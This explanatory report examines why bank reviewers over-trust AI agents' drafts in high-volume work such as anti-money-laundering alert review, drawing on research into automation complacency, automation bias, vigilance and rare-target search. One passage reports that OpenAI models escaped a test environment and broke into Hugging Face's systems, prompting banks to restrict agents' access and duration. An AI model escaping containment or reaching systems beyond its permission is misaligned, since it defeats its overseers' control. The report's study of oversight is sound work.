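# Rubber-stamping and over-delegation: why bank staff over-trust AI agents in high-volume work

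## What is rubber-stamping in a bank's review of AI agents' work?

Rubber-stamping is approving work without any check that could have revealed an error in it. It has become a concern in banking because banks now give a growing share of their routine casework to AI agents and ask employees to approve the results. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data, and then produces a result or takes an action. The reviewer is the employee who must approve, change, reject or escalate that result.

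Over-delegation is a related failure in which an employee leaves the agent to make a judgement that she is responsible for making. Approving a loan summary without opening the borrower's accounts is rubber-stamping. If a credit officer lets the agent decide whether the borrower's excuse for a bad year is believable, she has over-delegated, even if she reads every line of the answer.

### One alert, from monitoring system to approval

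Suspicious-transaction alerts make a good first case because US guidance describes the human steps in some detail. Banks must look for signs of money laundering and file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they find them. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which writes the common handbook for US bank examiners, sets out the steps in order in its Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) guidance, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*.

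An invented customer, a garden centre, deposits between $8,000 and $9,500 in cash on each of six days in April. US banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid that report sometimes split a large sum into smaller deposits, which bankers call structuring. The bank's monitoring software has a rule for deposits just under the limit, so it raises an alert before anyone has judged whether the deposits are suspicious.

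Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, divide the material in an anti-money laundering (AML) alert into the rule that triggered it, the transactions in the period, the customer's profile, the bank's own policies and any earlier cases. An analyst working by hand has to fetch most of this from separate systems, but an AI agent can do the fetching instead. The financial technology company FIS (2026), which sells one such agent, says it assembles the whole evidence package when the case opens and compares the activity with "typologies", the known patterns of laundering.

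The agent then drafts a conclusion. In the design Torres and colleagues propose, the draft contains a recommendation (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a confidence level, a written rationale, citations to the evidence and suggested next steps. For the garden centre, it might recommend dismissal because spring is the busy season and the cash total matches last April's.

According to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026), every output of the FIS product is a recommendation, no case closes until an analyst confirms it, and each statement links to its source record. Suppose the draft is wrong. Last April the same total arrived as three deposits of about $17,000, all of which the bank reported, and this year someone has split the money into smaller deposits. A reviewer who reads the rationale carefully, finds it coherent and approves it has still rubber-stamped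 it, because nothing she did could have exposed the mistake. Opening the records of last year's deposits would have exposed it, but that takes a few minutes and turns up nothing on most alerts.

AI-written drafts vary in how much a reviewer can check. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) prints two narratives that a language model wrote in a production system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. In the first, the model cites 97 counterparties and nine countries in 180 days, which an analyst can verify. In the second, it reasons more loosely that a short time since the last account opening "could indicate a sudden increase in account activity". Analysts confirmed both alerts as genuine, so a reviewer who looks only at the verdict has no reason to object to the second narrative, even though its argument is weak.

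If the analyst escalates the case, an investigator researches it and documents a recommendation, which typically goes to one person or a committee for a final decision. Agents work at this stage too. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that plan the inquiry, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and draft the suspicious activity report (SAR) for a human investigator to refine. The bank must file any SAR within 30 calendar days of initial detection, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

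If the analyst dismisses the alert, the matter can end there. According to the FFIEC handbook, the 30-day clock starts once a review has found the activity suspicious, not when software flags the transaction, so a wrongly dismissed alert never starts it. The dismissal may also leave little record. The handbook tells banks to document decisions not to file, but regulators have since clarified, in answers that KPMG summarises, that the law does not require them to. Unlike a mistaken escalation, which at least one more person reviews, a mistaken dismissal may get no further review. It is the typical missed anomaly, a case that a reviewer approved or closed when someone should have stopped or escalated it.

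### Maker, checker and the other queues

Bankers call the underlying arrangement maker-checker control. One person prepares a transaction or file, and a different person approves it. This is also called a four-eyes check, or a six-eyes check when three people must agree. In American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*, Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America operations executive, gives high-value payments, standing instructions on where to settle a trade, and sanctions screening as examples.

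If makers err in 2 cases out of 100 and checkers catch nine in ten of those errors, 2 cases in 1,000 get through with an error. That catch rate assumes that the checker examines each case herself. If she takes the maker's word instead, both of them have signed but only the maker has examined the case. The same calculation applies when the maker is an AI agent, but the agent works much faster, so the checker has more cases to review.

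(Chabria also knows of a bank that is considering the reverse, with agents doing the four-eyes check on work that people prepare. There the risk is that the human maker grows careless because the agent will presumably catch the slip.)

The same pattern of prepared answer and human approval recurs, or soon may, in several other queues:

- **Customer checks.** Staff verify who a customer is, who owns the business and where its money comes from. Nasdaq Verafin (2026), a vendor of financial-crime software, sells one agent for enhanced due diligence, the deeper check on high-risk customers, and another for sanctions alerts.
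- **Loan files.** FIS has credit decisions on its list of agents to build. An official of the European Banking Authority has already said, in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, that people should check the results of AI credit assessments.
- **Payments.** The custody bank BNY uses an agent to validate payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*.
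- **Reconciliations.** Staff match two records of the same transactions and explain any difference. A neighbouring task appears in PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026): a client writes to ask why a transfer has not settled, and an agent reads the message and pulls the records.

Most alerts that bank staff review are harmless. The Paypers cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives, so an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right at least 90% of the time. A bank also cannot reduce the number of alerts solely to fit its existing staffing, because examiners who follow the FFIEC procedures check for this.

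### Agents in banks in late 2026

Reports differ on how widely financial firms use AI agents. Nasdaq Verafin says more than 650 financial institutions have adopted its agents since late 2025. American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI* reports that BNY had 100 "digital employees" in 2025, each with its own login and a human manager. By October 2026 BNY had about 400 agents, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026). Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's Claude, according to Anthropic, as cited in PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). But a partner at the consultancy Bain told Bloomberg in 2026, in an article carried by The Business Times, that AI was still experimental at most financial firms and confined to "very narrow areas". Both accounts can be true, because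 a count of adopters doesn't show how many alerts or files the agents handle at each firm.

The most detailed account of how banks supervise agents is a Reuters report from autumn 2026, published in English by Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* and in German by cash.ch as *Insider*. It relies largely on unnamed sources. The report says that all the major US banks use agents, in areas that include payments and wealth management. Several banks tightened their controls after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. These banks now limit how long an agent can work and which systems it can reach, and they block its access to passwords and activity logs. One source said that banks need to record what an agent did and whether a person approved it.

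Most of these measures protect a bank against an agent that does something nobody asked for, but they offer little protection when an agent does its assigned job, gets the answer wrong and a person approves it. The log entry for the approval is the same whether that person spent ten minutes checking the evidence or two seconds clicking a button.

Vendors sell the agents largely on speed. Amalgamated Bank, which helped FIS design its agent, expects it to cut the time for a first alert review by more than 90% and for a deeper case investigation by about 98%. The Paypers describes these figures as projections, not results. According to the same article, analysts spend 40% to 60% of investigation time assembling data. If that held at Amalgamated, an agent that did all the assembling would save 60% at most. The rest of the projected saving would have to come from the time analysts now spend thinking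 about the case, and although some of that thinking may be unnecessary, some of it is needed to check the agent's work.

The next step removes the reviewer from part of the queue. Nasdaq Verafin announced in June 2026 that its agents would be able to close false positives on their own and surface only the alerts that need a closer look, with each bank choosing how much human review to keep. There would be no approval to rubber-stamp for the alerts an agent closed on its own, because the bank's policy would have openly delegated that judgement to the agent.

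### Four outcomes of a review

An agent's output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or does not, which gives four outcomes. The figures below are invented. They cover 1,000 alerts, and the agent's recommendation is wrong on 40 of them.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer changes or rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right (960)** | 940: correct result | 20: good work lost |
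| **Output wrong (40)** | 30: error gets through | 10: error caught |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, which in the table is 10 of 40, or 25%. The override rate is the share of all outputs that she changes or rejects, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. Banks can calculate the override rate from their logs, but usually not the detection rate, because they don't know which outputs were wrong. To get around this, a bank can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue to test whether reviewers find them.

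Discussions of over-trust can easily overlook the top right cell. With this reviewer, the bank ends up with 50 wrong results, 30 that she let through and 20 that she created. If she had approved everything unread, it would have had 40. Whether her review was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Twenty needless investigations may be justified if she caught ten laundering cases, but if she only stopped ten needless escalations, the bank has gained nothing. Researchers therefore set the goal as appropriate reliance, which means accepting the outputs that are right and rejecting the ones that are wrong, so a reviewer who is suspicious of everything would also do badly.

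The table does not show rubber-stamping. Most of the 940 correct acceptances could be rubber stamps, and the results would look the same until the agent's error rate rose.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have more specific terms for what goes wrong in the bottom row. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias means using the system's recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The resulting mistakes take two forms. Approving the garden centre's dismissal is an error of commission, because the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as would happen if the reviewer never looked at the owner's second account because it raised no alert.

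### A claim to be tested

In a 2026 Deloitte article on the risks of AI agents in banking, Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues write that employees "may over-trust or misinterpret agent output" where interfaces are poor or explanations unclear. They say this could lead to "rubber-stamping, over-delegation of judgment, and missed anomalies, especially in high-volume workflows".

None of the article's 28 endnotes supports these two sentences, so they are best read as a hypothesis, though a plausible one from people who advise banks. The hypothesis holds only if bad screens and unclear explanations cause over-trust, over-trust makes people check less, less checking lets through anomalies that a proper check would have caught, and high volume makes all this worse. Each of these claims could be false separately.

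The part about causes looks the least secure. In experiments on complacency, people tend to stop checking a system because it is usually right, and a better screen does not change how often the agent is right. The rarity of errors may matter as well. People searching for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and errors are rare in a long queue of mostly correct drafts. A clear explanation might even make errors harder to catch, if it makes a wrong answer more convincing.

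The remedy depends on which of these is true. If the screen and the explanation are to blame, a bank can redesign them and expect its detection rate to rise. If reviewers approve by habit because the agent is nearly always right, making these clearer will not be enough. The bank may need to interrupt that habit, for example with cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think before accepting advice, such as by recording their own decision before they see the agent's. Goss and colleagues doubt that banks can put a person at every step, since this "could defeat the purpose and negate efficiency gains". With fewer human checks, it is more important to know whether those that remain catch errors.

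## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

People check a reliable system less often mainly because other work competes for their attention and nothing visible happens when they look away. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave this explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. Researchers had mostly studied automation complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

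One explanation is a feedback loop. After a system performs well for a while, the person using it comes to expect that. Because the system seems to be working, she moves some of her attention to other tasks that need her now. She may stop opening the underlying data, or she may open it and look without taking it in. Usually this does no harm, because the output is right. When the output is wrong and she misses it, she often gets no sign of the error, so the system still seems to her to have been right every time. She then expects even more of it and checks still less. If she does notice a failure, she trusts the system less and starts checking again.

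Alert review in a bank meets the conditions for this loop. The competing task is the next alert, or the case notes for the last one. Feedback is poor because a wrongly dismissed alert may get no further review, as the first section explained. An analyst could approve the agent's dismissal of ten laundering cases in a year and remember the agent as never having been wrong. This could happen even if she is diligent and knows the agent can make mistakes.

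### Steady reliability and competing tasks

Much of this is based on an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

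The researchers set the routine to catch a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the switching routine caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for those with the constant routine. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the monitoring to do, participants detected failures very well, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. Monitoring was therefore poor when both the automation's reliability was constant and participants had something else to do.

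Steady performance seems to have been enough to make people stop watching, even when the system was mediocre. The constant group included people whose routine missed over four malfunctions in ten. A bank may therefore be wrong to hope that staff will stay alert because they know its agent is imperfect. An agent that makes the same modest share of mistakes month after month is also a constant routine.

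### Following the aid against the instruments

A reviewer has to watch for missed malfunctions and also judge recommendations, some of which are wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both situations in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by comparing people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

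Eighty undergraduates flew eight short flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. The students had to press the right button for each event. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. If a student ignored a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds, and the screen then showed no sign of the miss.

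On the six events that the aid did not flag, students without an aid caught 97% and students with one caught about 59%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65%, but her reported mean of 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%.) Students with the aid made even more errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%) even though the gauge or map that contradicted the aid was on the same screen. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

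Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it was wrong. A bank that measured only total accuracy would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but it would not know that its users were following most of the wrong instructions. Whether the overall gain is worth having depends on how serious the six additional errors are.

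The students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. On average, they followed the aid too much even though they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. This is relevant to the Deloitte hypothesis, in which over-trust leads to missed anomalies. Asking bank staff how far they trust an agent might not show how closely they check it.

Students also tended to make more errors if they believed that following the aid made responses more accurate, or that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. Each belief correlated at 0.44 with errors of omission and at around 0.6 with errors of commission. The belief about responsibility resembles over-delegation. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had done, and a correlation cannot show that the belief came first.

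The steering results fit the attention account badly. If the aid let students move their attention from the gauges to the steering, they should have steered better, and they did not. They also found the session just as hard as the students without an aid did. Perhaps they didn't use the freed attention for anything useful. Errors of commission need further explanation anyway, because the wrong instruction pointed to a particular gauge, and a glance at it would have exposed the mistake. Either the students didn't look, or they looked and believed the aid instead.

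In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that errors of omission came from lapses in vigilance, while errors of commission came partly from failing to consider other information and partly from believing that the aid had better judgement. In a bank, drawing a reviewer's attention to the source record will therefore help if she never looked at it, but not if she looked and decided that the agent's judgement was better than hers.

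### The first failure after a run of correct answers

The aid in the students' flights failed a dozen times, but a reviewer of a good agent may go weeks before meeting its first serious mistake. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examined how people respond to a first failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. One group had a decision aid that performed perfectly for several trials and then failed without warning. For some of them the aid disappeared, and for others it gave wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

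While the aid was correct, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with a lower workload. These gains reversed when the aid gave wrong advice or stopped giving advice. People whose aid stopped took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy from missing advice to complacency and the loss from wrong advice to automation bias.

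A bank's agent rarely disappears the way the aid did in the experiment, where people could tell it had gone and that they had to do the work themselves. The agent produces a draft for every alert, including the ones it has misunderstood, so its failures mostly resemble the more harmful condition. If the garden centre's owner has a second account and the agent never looks at it, the reviewer still sees a complete rationale about the first account, with no gap to show that the second is missing.

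In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a lecture for NASA, Wickens (2021) explains that people handle the first failure particularly badly because they do not expect it at all. They may not notice that something is wrong. If they do, they may not understand it, because they haven't been making the decisions themselves and people remember their own actions better than a machine's. After long use, they may also have lost the skill to take over. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, another process-control experiment, also found significantly worse diagnosis when a fault coincided with the aid's first failure.

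Automation that does more of the work helps more when it is right and does more damage when it is wrong. In the lecture, Wickens illustrates this with a simulated robotic arm. Some participants steered it by hand, some followed a guide line on the display, and some let an autopilot follow the line for them. Participants practiced for hours. The guidance was then correct for six trials, but on the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the line into a table. Participants using the autopilot had performed best in the routine trials but did worst on this one. Those who steered along the line themselves kept much of the benefit with little of the harm.

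An agent that only gathers the records for an alert is like the guide line, and an agent that also drafts the dismissal is closer to the autopilot. The analogy is loose, since a reviewer must at least click before the bank acts on the draft. But it suggests that banks are automating the riskier part of the work when they have agents write conclusions as well as gather evidence.

### Experience, training, a second person and accountability

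Banks try to prevent careless checking by hiring experienced people, training them, requiring a second signature and making someone accountable. Researchers have tested versions of all four measures, with disappointing results overall.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They also wrote that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. However, one of the experiments had a more encouraging result on training.

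Skitka ran the experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the simulator and the other helped monitor it while working through multiplication problems. The experimenters told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others that they must. A third group also had to verify the instructions, and was taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

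Neither the second person nor the word on the screen made a difference to either kind of error, and an order to verify had no reliable effect. Teaching people about the errors reduced errors of commission, in which they followed a wrong instruction, by about a third. People who had just had this training still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. They missed just as many events when the aid was silent. The published version, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the same pattern.

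The result for pairs is directly relevant to maker-checker control, although the two students watched the same screen at the same time and a bank's checker reviews the file afterwards. Like the helper, who had arithmetic to do, the checker has other work, and she also knows that someone else has looked.

Studies have found mixed results on whether holding people accountable reduces their over-reliance on automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline-type scenarios to pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may help, or conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable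 and to check. In a 2000 study of students, however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias when they held participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

| Measure | Participants | Errors of omission | Errors of commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person | Students | No effect | No effect |
| An order to verify | Students | No effect | No reliable effect |
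| "Verify" on the screen | Students | No effect | No effect |
| Training about the errors | Students | No effect | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 |
| Imposed accountability | Pilots | No significant effect on performance | No significant effect on performance |
| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance | Students | Fewer | Fewer |

The conflict may arise because pilots already consider themselves responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter's warning adds little. Bank analysts, whose names go on every dismissal, may be more like the pilots, though nobody has established this. The effect may also depend on what a person is accountable for, since an analyst who answers for the number of alerts she closes has a reason to check less.

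The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. Memory can therefore be unreliable evidence of what someone checked. If a bank asks an analyst months later what she looked at before closing the garden centre's alert, she may sincerely describe deposit records that she never opened.

### From simulators to present AI systems

All of these experiments used simple automation, and most used students or flight tasks. An aid that announces a red gauge is very different from an agent that writes two pages about a customer. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 peer-reviewed studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants, to see how automation bias appears in work with AI.

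They found that automation bias persists, and that it depends on people's professional expertise, their knowledge of AI and the effort needed to verify an answer, as well as on trust and attention. The harder it is to verify that a system is right, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. The researchers also use earlier reviews to correct the picture from 1993. Automation bias occurs in people doing a single task as well as in people doing several, and it is tied more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks.

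That last finding suggests that bank reviewers could over-trust an agent more than the students in the simulator over-trusted their aid. A student could see that the aid was wrong by glancing at a gauge, but to see that the agent is wrong about the garden centre, a reviewer must find last April's deposits and notice that they came in different amounts. This comparison is an inference, though. Romeo and Conti also treat complacency and automation bias as one thing, so we can't tell from their review which of the two dominates. Their search ended before most of the bank agents described in the first section were in use.

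According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part in a study of how AI predictions affected their judgments of how likely patients were to need urgent care. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by over 100% on the researchers' measure, even where the accompanying data did not support the prediction. The study used ten patient cases, according to Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025). Ten cases give people little chance to build trust through a long run of correct predictions, so people may defer to an AI system from the start as well as learn to defer over time. The study shows little about experts because it included only 12 licensed nurses.

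A study of radiologists provides better evidence on that. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced were about 36 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

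So the tendency to follow wrong advice carries over to AI and to professionals. Outside the simulator, there is weaker evidence that checking declines gradually over weeks of good performance. Testing that requires studies that follow the same people for a long time, and experiments that last an hour or cover ten cases are too short.

### When is it rational to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, so it makes sense to look least often at whatever fails least often. Even a person who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures because they happen while she is looking elsewhere. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency; a researcher must show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

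A simplified version for a bank needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's output is wrong, *d* the probability that a full check exposes the error, *H* the harm if it gets through and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of alerts, a full check finds 80% of errors, and each check takes $6 of an analyst's time. Checking is then worthwhile if a missed error does more than $375 of harm. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, the threshold rises to $3,750, and the analyst should stop checking alerts where a mistake would do less harm than that. If she rightly checks only a random fifth of the queue, she will catch 16% of the errors, so a low catch rate can be consistent with perfect judgement.

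The objection is a sound point about evidence, and it particularly weakens the 1993 experiment, which counted detections but did not measure how often people looked. However, it does not explain all the results. A rational monitor would have closely watched a routine that missed over 40% of malfunctions, yet people with that routine were in the group that monitored badly. Skitka's students thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong and knew the gauges were always right, yet they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. That seems unlikely to have been the best use of their attention, although nobody calculated what the best use would have been.

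Sensible reasoning can also go wrong because the analyst has to estimate *p* from only the errors she has found. Say she approves 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, and fully checks 200. Those 200 contain about four errors, of which she finds about three. If she divides three errors by 1,000 approvals, she gets an error rate of 0.3%, when the true rate is 2%. Dividing by the 200 drafts she checked would give 1.5%, which is much closer. The low estimate gives her a reason to check fewer drafts, so she finds fewer errors and thinks even better of the agent. Parasuraman and Manzey described this loop, which can trap a reviewer who is trying to use her time well.

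The formula also doesn't specify whose interests to count. A missed laundering case harms the bank and the public, while checking takes up the analyst's time. A rate of checking that suits the analyst may therefore be far too low for the bank.

A low detection rate or a fast approval alone does not justify calling a bank reviewer complacent. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that even the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and so the wrong remedy, typically more training or a new procedure. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "automation abuse" for a failure by designers and managers, who automate what they can without due regard for human performance and leave the operator with whatever work remains. Approving an agent's drafts all day could easily be that kind of job.

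To support the charge, the bank needs a standard to measure her against. For the garden centre, it would have to say that a proper check includes opening last year's deposits, decide how often the risk justifies that check, and show from its logs that she opened them less often although she had the time. If the check takes eight minutes and the bank allows her four per alert, the logs will show the same unopened records, but the bank's time limit will have determined how often she could check.

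## Why are rare errors missed in long queues?

A reviewer can miss errors even if she doesn't over-trust the agent and intends to check every case. In a long queue, her attention falls over the session, errors are rare, and she may have too little time for each case. These problems tend to occur together in a bank, but they produce different patterns of missed errors. If falling attention is the cause, she will miss more errors at the end of a long stretch than at the start, and a break will help. If rarity is the cause, the time of day will make no difference. If she has too little time, she will miss errors even when she is fresh and errors are common.

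### Attention over a session

In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. About once every two minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Some watched for two hours.

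*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research for tank crews, reports that participants' accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

Asking people to concentrate seems to do little. Mackworth told some participants to be on high alert at certain moments because an aircraft was supposedly entering a danger zone, but the warning made no difference. A phone call urging participants to try harder sharply improved their performance, but *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes this to the interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

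Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a session. People may get worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, become more reluctant to report one when they are unsure, or briefly stop looking. According to the review, there is good evidence of growing reluctance, but brief lapses can look like a loss of ability in the data.

A lapse in attention matters less when the signal stays in view. A brief signal, such as a skipped step, is gone in a second, while a loan file stays on the screen until the reviewer acts. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people do not get worse over time at detecting signals that persist, so banks shouldn't assume that staff who review documents get worse after exactly half an hour. A tired reviewer can still close the file too soon, because she decides when to move on.

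### Rare targets

In a simulated baggage check in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This effect differs from the decline Mackworth found, because his skips were about as rare in the first half-hour as in the last.

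Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They note that in a wide range of tasks, making targets rare has raised misses from 10% to 30% or 40%. In their analysis, people became much less willing to say a target was present when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. This average is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

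In one account of the effect, a searcher decides how much evidence she needs before calling something a target and how long to look before giving up. In alert review, she might explain away an odd deposit that she would have questioned if laundering were common, or close the file before reaching that deposit. In experiments, people can also get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it too quickly, and clicking "approve" is a similar action. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to attention drifting away from the task. If they are right, rarity and falling attention are harder to separate than the experiments suggest.

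The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Searching in pairs did not help, nor did forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also led to more false alarms.

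### The reviewer's threshold

Signal detection theory explains how a reviewer can miss more errors without becoming less perceptive. The theory treats her as if she gave each draft a suspicion score. The scores of correct drafts form one bell curve, and the scores of wrong drafts form another, centered higher. The curves overlap because some correct drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations.

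She rejects every draft that scores above a threshold. Her criterion is how far that threshold lies above the midpoint between the two peaks. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a high one means she rejects only drafts that look very suspicious.

Let *p* be the share of drafts that are wrong. If a missed error and a needless rejection are equally costly, she should reject a draft only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. At a distance *x* above the midpoint, a wrong draft is e^(*d′x*) times as likely as a correct one to get that score. But correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by (1 − *p*)/*p* to one. These two ratios balance when

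criterion = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

Her detection rate is then Φ(*d′*/2 − criterion), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose *d′* is 2. When half the drafts are wrong, the criterion is zero and the reviewer catches Φ(1), or about 84% of the errors. When 1% are wrong, the criterion rises to ln(99)/2, or about 2.3, and she catches Φ(−1.3), or about 10%. In a batch of 1,000 drafts with 10 errors, she would miss about nine errors and reject a correct draft in about every other batch, for an average of 9.5 mistakes per batch. Approving everything unread would result in ten mistakes, so when errors are this rare, careful review barely improves overall accuracy.

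A bank does not want its reviewers to maximise accuracy, though, because a missed laundering case usually does more harm than a needless rejection. If a miss does *k* times as much harm, the criterion becomes ln((1 − *p*)/(*kp*)) / *d′*. The table applies this formula to the same 1,000 drafts.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a needless rejection | Criterion | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct drafts rejected, of 990 |
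|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.30 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 1.15 | 4.4 | 16 |
| 99 times | 0 | 8.4 | 157 |

A large enough penalty for misses restores the original 84%, but the reviewer then sends back 157 correct drafts to catch eight wrong ones. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

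Giving reviewers better evidence is a less wasteful remedy. If opening the source records raises *d′* from 2 to 3, a reviewer who considers missed errors and false rejections equally bad will catch about 49% of the errors instead of 10%, and will reject only about one in 990 correct drafts.

These results assume an ideal reviewer, and real people may not move their thresholds so far. The searchers in the experiments typically missed 30% to 40% of rare targets, not 90%. They may have had clearer evidence than a *d′* of 2 implies, or cared more about finding targets than about being right on average.

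### From baggage images to bank files

In laboratory search tasks, people usually know what they are looking for, and any target is visible in the picture. In the garden centre's alert, the reviewer has to open last April's deposits to find the agent's mistake. Until she does, she can barely tell a wrong draft from a correct one, and becoming more suspicious of every draft would mostly make her reject correct ones. Document review could therefore produce worse results than baggage search.

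However, Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the low-prevalence effect for workplaces with little immediate feedback, which usually include alert review. Many experiments told people after each image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the effect larger, perhaps because it kept reminding people how rare targets were. In an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces, which resembles an identity check at a bank, Papesh and colleagues found the effect only when they gave people feedback. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they began to count more borderline items as targets when real targets became rarer.

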